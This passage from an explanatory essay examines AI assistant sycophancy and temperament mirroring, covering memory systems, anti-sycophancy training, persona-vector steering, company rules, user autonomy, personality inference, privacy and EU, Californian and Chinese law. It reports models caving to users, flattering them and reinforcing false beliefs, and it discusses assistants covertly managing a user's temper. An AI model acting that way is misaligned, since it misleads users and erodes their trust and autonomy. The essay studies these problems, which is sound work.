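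The filter worked much less well when a memory contradicted evidence in front of the model. Three of the four models still followed the memory at least 80 per cent of the time. The filter may also have difficulty with temperament. A note that someone "worries easily" is arguably a fact about the user, but an assistant could use it either to explain a diagnosis gently or to play it down, and the label doesn't distinguish between these uses.

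Developers can also change how the system writes memories. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, the memory system that had made models much more sycophantic on moral questions, and checked that each version could still recall facts from long conversations.

| Version of the memory system | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on the recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.0% | 73.6% |
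| Warns that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Makes notes on the assistant's replies too | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Replaces the notes with a summary of the conversation | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best, probably because they kept the assistant's corrections alongside the user's claims. But the version tested couldn't update old summaries, so contradictions would build up over months. When the system made notes on the assistant's replies, it often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's beliefs. A user who had rejected a calmer reading of events could then end up with a profile that listed it as their own view.

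### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer whatever the user believes. They write questions with known answers, add a user's opinion to some of them, and reward the correct answer whether or not an opinion is present. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that this reduced sycophancy in a small model, SmolLM, from 24 to 1 per cent on 100 test questions, while the model's accuracy rose.

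That is a large improvement, but the test questions resembled the training ones and had correct answers. There is no reference answer for whether Mark meant to steal the analysis. A model could learn to ignore "I think the answer is B" and still give in when a user says "I need you to take my side".

It is also unclear which part of a model's training developers should fix. A model usually learns from examples of good replies before it learns from people's choices between replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared the two kinds of data by measuring how strongly each item matched a pattern inside the model associated with sycophancy. The choices did not consistently match the pattern more strongly than the example replies did, so cleaning up only the choices would probably leave much of the problem in place.

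A scoring model trained to detect sycophancy could supply the reward instead. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using their judge this way, because a model trained on the judge's scores would learn the particular way the judge applies the rules. For example, it might learn to add a sentence of sympathy and a sentence of disagreement to every reply.

### Persona vectors

When a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in 2025. To find the vector for sycophancy, researchers have the model answer the same questions under opposite instructions, such as to flatter the user or to be candid, and then subtract one set of average activations from the other:

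*v* = average activations when flattering − average activations when candid

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the idea. If the averages are (5, 1) for flattering answers and (2, 1) for candid ones, *v* is (3, 0). Researchers can then measure how far a new reply leans in that direction, or steer the model by adding a multiple of *v* while it writes:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *v*

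With *α* at −0.5, activations of (4, 2) become (2.5, 2), which should make the reply less flattering. Chen and colleagues also found that adding the vector during training could stop a model from acquiring the trait, because training then pushed the model less in that direction.

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) tried to find and steer 53 traits in two open models. Sycophancy was among the easiest to increase. Traits that the models already showed strongly, such as empathy, hardly changed. When the researchers steered one of the models towards two traits at once, the traits sometimes weakened each other. A developer who wants an assistant to be both warm and candid therefore can't assume that two settings that work separately will work together.

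Steering models away from sycophancy has worked less well than steering them toward it. When Sharma and colleagues combined their memory filter with steering away from sycophancy, Llama 8B's sycophancy fell from 35.8 to 31.3 per cent, but the drop was not statistically significant, and stronger steering eventually made some models' output break down. They also cite work by Matthew Buchan showing that a vector meant to reduce sycophancy can make a model less willing to agree with true statements. The vector may partly represent agreement in general, in which case subtracting it makes the model more likely to disagree whether or not the user is right.

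For now, persona vectors seem more promising for measuring a model's character than for controlling it. Before releasing a new "friendly" setting, a developer could use a persona vector to check whether the setting also makes the model more sycophantic.

### Stopping at the first concession

In *FIGS*, Pulipaka and colleagues found that 94 per cent of the sycophantic failures the judge cited came after the assistant's first reply. Models usually started well and then gave in to the user. Weilnhammer's team found that replacing one bad reply made later ones slightly safer, so it may help to catch the first concession before the user reads it.

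A second model could do this by comparing each draft reply with the earlier ones. Suppose the assistant has told the woman who wants to resign that it can't tell what Mark was up to. She writes, "I need you on my side," and the assistant drafts a reply calling him a thief. The system should reject that draft because it changes the assistant's position without any new facts. If she had instead pasted in a message from Mark admitting that he took her name off the slides, the system should accept the draft.

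Researchers don't seem to have tested a check like this in live conversations. It could miss a gradual shift, such as the assistant calling Mark careless, then selfish, then dishonest, because no single step is large enough to trigger it. Comparing every draft with the first reply would catch more of these shifts. The check would also need to track emotional tone separately, because an assistant can sound more outraged with each reply without changing what it says about the facts.

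### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Both companies publish rules that separate manner from judgement. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 versions that the assistant is there to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". The assistant may empathize with the reasons for a user's view, but "should not change its stance solely to agree with the user". In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance on delusions and mania, asking models to acknowledge feelings without reinforcing false beliefs. It also told models to support users' relationships with other people.

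Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude allows Claude to adapt its tone and style, but says that its "underlying values and personality should stay constant across such adjustments". Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and to be engaging only in the way that "a trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is. It accepts a person's reliance on Claude if that person, on reflection, would approve of it.

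| Situation | Guidance from OpenAI's rules | Guidance from Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| A user insists on a false claim | Keep the same stance | Be honest, but tactful |
| A user relies on the assistant for comfort | Support their ties to other people | Consider whether they would endorse the reliance on reflection |
| A user is always impatient, worried or rash | Not addressed in these passages | Not addressed in these passages |

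The last row, temperament, is not fully covered. An assistant could keep its stance, its honesty and its values and still answer a worried person in a worried voice, or carry out a rash person's request too fast. Anthropic's test of reliance comes closest to covering temperament. On reflection, the man with the twitching eyelid would probably not endorse asking the same question five times in an evening. But the test is about whether he should rely on Claude, and it doesn't address how Claude should sound when he does.

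The companies let users choose much of the assistant's manner. By late 2025, ChatGPT offered personalities that included Friendly, Candid, Efficient and Cynical, and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Claude offered styles such as Concise and Formal, and could also copy a style from samples of the user's writing, which is mirroring at the user's request.

OpenAI says its warmth control changes style but not capabilities. If the control works through instructions in the prompt, the closest evidence is a further test in which Ibrahim and colleagues prompted three models to be warm instead of training them. The loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent than after training, but it reached 14 points for Qwen 32B when users stated a wrong belief. Because those models are old, the result doesn't show that OpenAI's control fails, but it is a reason for OpenAI to test the control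 on sad and mistaken users.

Users may also struggle to predict what they are choosing. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, had people write instructions for an emotional support chatbot and guess what character it would have. When their guesses were compared with scores from persona vectors, people had misjudged 11 of 15 traits. The scores measure activity inside a small model rather than how it behaves in conversation, so some guesses may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests. Showing people the scores made them trust the chatbot more but didn't change how they revised their instructions. Even so, someone who feels hopeless might pick Cynical because it sounds like them, without expecting the assistant to agree that nothing will get better.

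## Who decides, and how could the assistant know?

An assistant that declines to match a user's temper overrides a choice like picking the Cynical setting, often without telling the user. This is justified only if the developer has a good reason to interfere and the assistant is right about the user.

### The right to bad company

Suppose a man tells his assistant, "When I rant about my brother, rant with me. I've already got a wife who tells me to calm down." He is an adult and isn't ill. Adults are free to choose hot-headed friends, angry music and risky holidays. Nobody would let a phone company soften a friend's voice because the call was making the man angrier.

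Now suppose the assistant mirrors his anger in a weaker form and steers him towards his brother's point of view without telling him. He thinks the assistant is on his side, and he can't object to being managed because he doesn't know it is happening. The company behind the assistant has decided which temper is good for him, and it also wants to avoid lawsuits and bad headlines. Its preferences about temperament then affect hundreds of millions of people.

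The evidence for overriding him is also weak. Experiments have shown harm from agreeing with people about their conflicts, but none has shown that an assistant that matches a user's temper leaves the user worse off. So the company would be restricting this man based on a guess about people in general.

Good intentions can easily lead to this kind of management. The AI ethicist writing in Nautilus suggests that a chatbot could use its knowledge of a user's personality to counteract the user's biases, but also calls for explicit opt-in consent to personality profiling. Without that consent, counteracting the user's biases would be what the man is complaining about.

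### Wanting, and wanting to want

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. An unwilling addict takes a drug but wishes the craving would go away, while a willing addict is happy to have the same craving.

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) applies this distinction to recommender systems. A feed that records only how long a video played can't detect whether the viewer wishes they had skipped it. Brown argues that such a feed therefore frustrates second-order desires by design.

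Many people do seem to have such desires. Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. 78 per cent set limits without any reward and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by an average of 22 minutes a day. This is good evidence that people want help limiting their phone use, but it doesn't show what tone they want from an assistant.

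Frankfurt's distinction answers the autonomy objection for only some users. If the man wishes he were less angry with his brother, an assistant that declines to feed his anger is serving that wish. If he has thought about his anger and is content with it, the distinction gives the assistant no reason to refuse him.

Second-order desires may not be decisive either. In 1975, the philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire should have more authority just because it is about another desire. A woman whose family has always called her "too much" may wish she were less angry, even though they treat her badly and she has good reason to be angry. An assistant that helped her suppress the anger would serve her second-order desire and her family's convenience.

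Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models*, count autonomy and usefulness among the benefits of personalization, and dependence, reinforced biases and lost privacy among the risks. They propose that the law set limits nobody can change, that companies add their own, and that users adapt the assistant within both. The assistant could then share the man's outrage but not help him threaten his brother. The difficulty is that a company could still rule out the furious companion for everyone.

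### Telling the user, or asking in advance

An assistant that says openly what it won't mirror isn't deceiving the user. It might tell the man, "I'll happily swear about your brother with you. I won't tell you he did it on purpose, because I've only heard your side." He then knows what the assistant will and won't do, and can argue or go elsewhere. Friends also decline to join in sometimes, and nobody thinks they are controlling him. This defence of declining openly is weaker if every major assistant declines the same things, because he then has few alternatives. It fails if the only notice is deep in the terms of service, where few users will see it.

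A choice the user makes in a calm moment is a stronger basis for declining to mirror a trait than a choice the company makes. Some people with bipolar disorder write self-binding directives, which ask clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. In a British survey reported by Tania Gergel and colleagues in 2021, 82 per cent of 565 people with bipolar disorder favoured the idea. But clinicians decide when such a directive applies, whereas an assistant would have to make that judgement from text.

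People can also be wrong when they are calm, like someone who stays in a miserable job because it seems bearable every morning. Users should therefore be able to undo settings they chose while calm, perhaps after a day's delay.

The man might also choose the furious companion when he is calm, and confirm the choice a month later. That would be about the best evidence of a second-order desire the assistant could get. The autonomy objection then holds for tone, but the assistant still doesn't have to believe everything he says about his brother.

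Most people will never make a choice like this. Brown cites research by Stray and colleagues, who found that many users see no point in the controls platforms already offer. These users get the default, and a developer who wants the default to vary with temperament has to infer temperament from what people type.

### How well can a model read temperament?

Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) ran the most realistic test in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?* They collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a model to place people in one of three groups for each Big Five trait. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that accuracy reached 61 per cent, and that the model did best on agreeableness and emotional stability. That is better than the 33 per cent expected from random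 guessing, but it still means the model's best result was wrong for about four people in ten. The model was a small, older language model, so current ones may do better.

Studies of larger models have had different results. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's personalities from their video diaries and spoken streams of thought. The scores agreed with the participants' ratings of themselves at least as well as established benchmarks do, such as ratings by people who know them. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, the study covered just over 160 people and didn't itself test the models against friends or family, so that comparison rests on other research.

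Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models Using Real-World Conversations*, found much weaker agreement in interviews with 555 adults. No correlation between the models' scores and people's own answers was above 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers ran one model repeatedly, it gave much the same scores each time, so consistent scores aren't necessarily correct. But they had first removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts. Standard lists of common words include "I" and "not", so removing them may have made the models look worse than they are.

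The material probably matters too. A stream of thought is likely to reveal more about a person than a month of questions about spreadsheets.

Asking users to check the result is of limited help. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, 33 people answered 20 conversational questions and then a standard questionnaire. The two sets of scores correlated only moderately, from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, with neuroticism at 0.44. Yet people rated both as about equally accurate, roughly 4 out of 5. Someone who sees "quick-tempered" in their memory profile may therefore accept it even if it is wrong.

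### A trait that one user in twenty has

Inference is least reliable for uncommon traits. Suppose 5 per cent of users have a seriously hot temper, and a detector is right about 90 per cent of the people who have it and 90 per cent of those who don't. Among 1,000 users, 50 have the trait and the detector flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 people it flags, 95 (68 per cent) don't have the trait.

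The table describes 10,000 hypothetical users. The 500 with the highest questionnaire scores count as having the trait, and the assistant flags the 500 with the highest estimated scores. The calculation assumes that both sets of scores follow a bell curve. The studies above suggest that real detectors would do worse.

| Correlation between estimate and questionnaire | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged |
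|---|---|---|
| 0.27 (highest in Zhu and colleagues) | 65 | 435 |
| 0.44 (neuroticism in *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*) | 105 | 395 |
| 0.58 (extraversion in the same study) | 150 | 350 |
| 0.80 (hypothetical) | 250 | 250 |

In each row, the assistant also misses as many people with the trait as it wrongly flags. At a correlation of 0.44, it would wrongly treat 395 people as hot-tempered and miss 395 of the 500 who are. The measured correlations are uncertain, particularly those from only 33 people, but half the flags would be wrong even at a correlation of 0.80.

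*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) infers personality from real chats to compare ways of representing personas, and it also warns against treating any one person's profile as reliable.

### Directness, dialect and autism

The assistant will make these errors more often with some groups than with others. In a 1989 comparison of requests in several languages, Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper found that speakers of Argentinian Spanish and Hebrew were direct much more often than speakers of Australian English. "Send me the file" can be friendly in one language but sound curt when its speakers write the same thing in another.

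Dialect causes similar mistakes. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained to detect offensive language were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The models had learned this from human labels. People labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers pointed out the dialect, so better labelling instructions may help.

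Autistic people often have the same problem, because others may mistake their literal or very direct speech for rudeness. Typed text may reduce this problem. In 2017, Noah Sasson and colleagues found that people formed worse first impressions of autistic adults than of non-autistic adults from video or audio, but not from transcripts of the same speech. However, the transcripts came from short introductions, so the finding may not apply to months of blunt requests.

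An assistant could reduce these errors by comparing a message with the user's usual style. For example, capital letters mean little from someone who always uses them. But the comparison requires a record of how the person writes, which is private information.

### Responding to the message or to the profile

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, give another reason to be cautious about labels. They collected three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users, each post from a different forum, and had a model score every post on 26 psychological characteristics. About 74 per cent of the variation in scores was between posts by the same person, which is similar to what psychologists have found for moment-to-moment changes in people's states.

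Some of that variation is probably error. Harry and colleagues scored every post by two methods, and the two sets of scores were barely correlated for individual characteristics (0.06 on average). But whether the scores changed because of mood or error, the scores for one post were a poor guide to those for the next.

Labels can also distort training. The team gave three reward models identical replies with different descriptions of the user. Compared with giving no description, describing the user as distressed and vulnerable raised one model's scores and lowered the other two's. A developer could therefore train an assistant to treat distressed people better or worse without deciding to.

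Often the assistant doesn't need to label the user. A resignation is hard to take back whoever sends it, and the man with the twitching eyelid has repeated his question in one evening. A short pause before an irreversible payment barely inconveniences a careful person, so a developer can apply it to everyone instead of guessing who is impulsive. An assistant can also misread what a user writes, but the user can correct that in their next message, while a wrong label might affect replies for months.

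Some problems, such as a growing preoccupation with calories, show only over time. For these, the assistant could record what happened ("asked about skipping meals on nine days this month") instead of a conclusion ("obsessive about food"). The user can check a count more easily than a judgment about their character.

It could then ask the user about the pattern. Brown discusses the philosopher Casey Doyle's objection to letting algorithms tell people what is in their own minds. Doyle argues that these algorithms generalize from other people who behave similarly, but what a person wants is partly up to that person. Brown replies that an algorithm can raise a question without settling it. For example, the assistant could ask, "You've made three big purchases after midnight this month. Do you want me to hold the next one until morning?"

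When an assistant asks a user about a trait it has inferred, it should show the evidence for the inference. In one of Brown's examples, a progressive Muslim woman sees posts aimed at conservative Muslims, concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and distances herself from her relatives. The system may have chosen those posts using only her location.

### What a psychological profile costs

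Assistants already store a good deal of this information. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 ChatGPT memories donated by 80 users who had requested their own data. A search for phrases such as "remember" found that users had explicitly requested only 4 per cent of the memories. About half contained psychological information, such as that a user feared failure when making major career decisions. That category also included goals and knowledge, so the share describing temperament would be far smaller. Of the 80 users, 35 per cent had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive details unless the user asked.

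Deleting the memories might not be enough, because a model can work out much of the same information again from old chats. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that, in the most extreme case, a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation. The Future of Privacy Forum also warns that an assistant acting for a user may reveal private details without permission, such as a health condition in a message to a colleague.

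The same profile can be used for or against the user. If it notes that someone spends rashly when elated, an assistant could wait before paying, or an advertiser could time an offer to that mood. The note is also useful to a thief, an employer or a spouse in a custody dispute. A wrong profile can do much of the same damage, since its readers may be unable to tell that it is wrong.

### What the law requires

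The EU's AI Act comes closest to a rule about exploiting temperament. As the law firm DAC Beachcroft summarizes it, Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The company doesn't have to intend this.

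The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept its main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The newest ban, on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

The Act's list of vulnerabilities doesn't include a quick temper. Disability can include long-term mental illness, so a system that exploited someone's bipolar disorder might break the rule, while one that exploited ordinary impulsiveness probably wouldn't. A separate clause, Article 5(1)(a), bans harmful manipulation and deception whether or not the person is vulnerable. The Act also restricts emotion recognition at work and in schools, but only when it uses biometric data such as faces and voices, so the restriction doesn't cover inferring anger from the words of a typed message.

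The European Commission's guidelines help with borderline cases. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that their examples of exploitation include unpredictable, personalized rewards that encourage compulsive play. According to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, regulators should consider cumulative effects and whether the harm is reversible. Cumulative effects could matter when an assistant gives a hundred answers about dieting that each look harmless. The guidelines treat personalized recommendations as lawful persuasion if they are based on transparent algorithms and the user's preferences, so there is a legal as well as a moral reason for openness.

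EU data protection law covers a user's profile. It gives people a right to see what a company holds about them and protects health data more strictly than most other data. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this stricter protection extends to information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact. A note such as "asks about cancer when anxious" might therefore count as health data even though it contains no diagnosis.

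California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. The law doesn't regulate whether a chatbot matches an adult's anger or anxiety.

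China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace human relationships or foster dependence. It also required them to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when users showed extreme emotion or addiction, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Final rules can differ from a draft, but this approach has an obvious drawback. A provider needs only a clock to enforce the two-hour reminder, but assessing every user's emotions and dependence means collecting the kind of psychological information that is most sensitive and easiest to get wrong.
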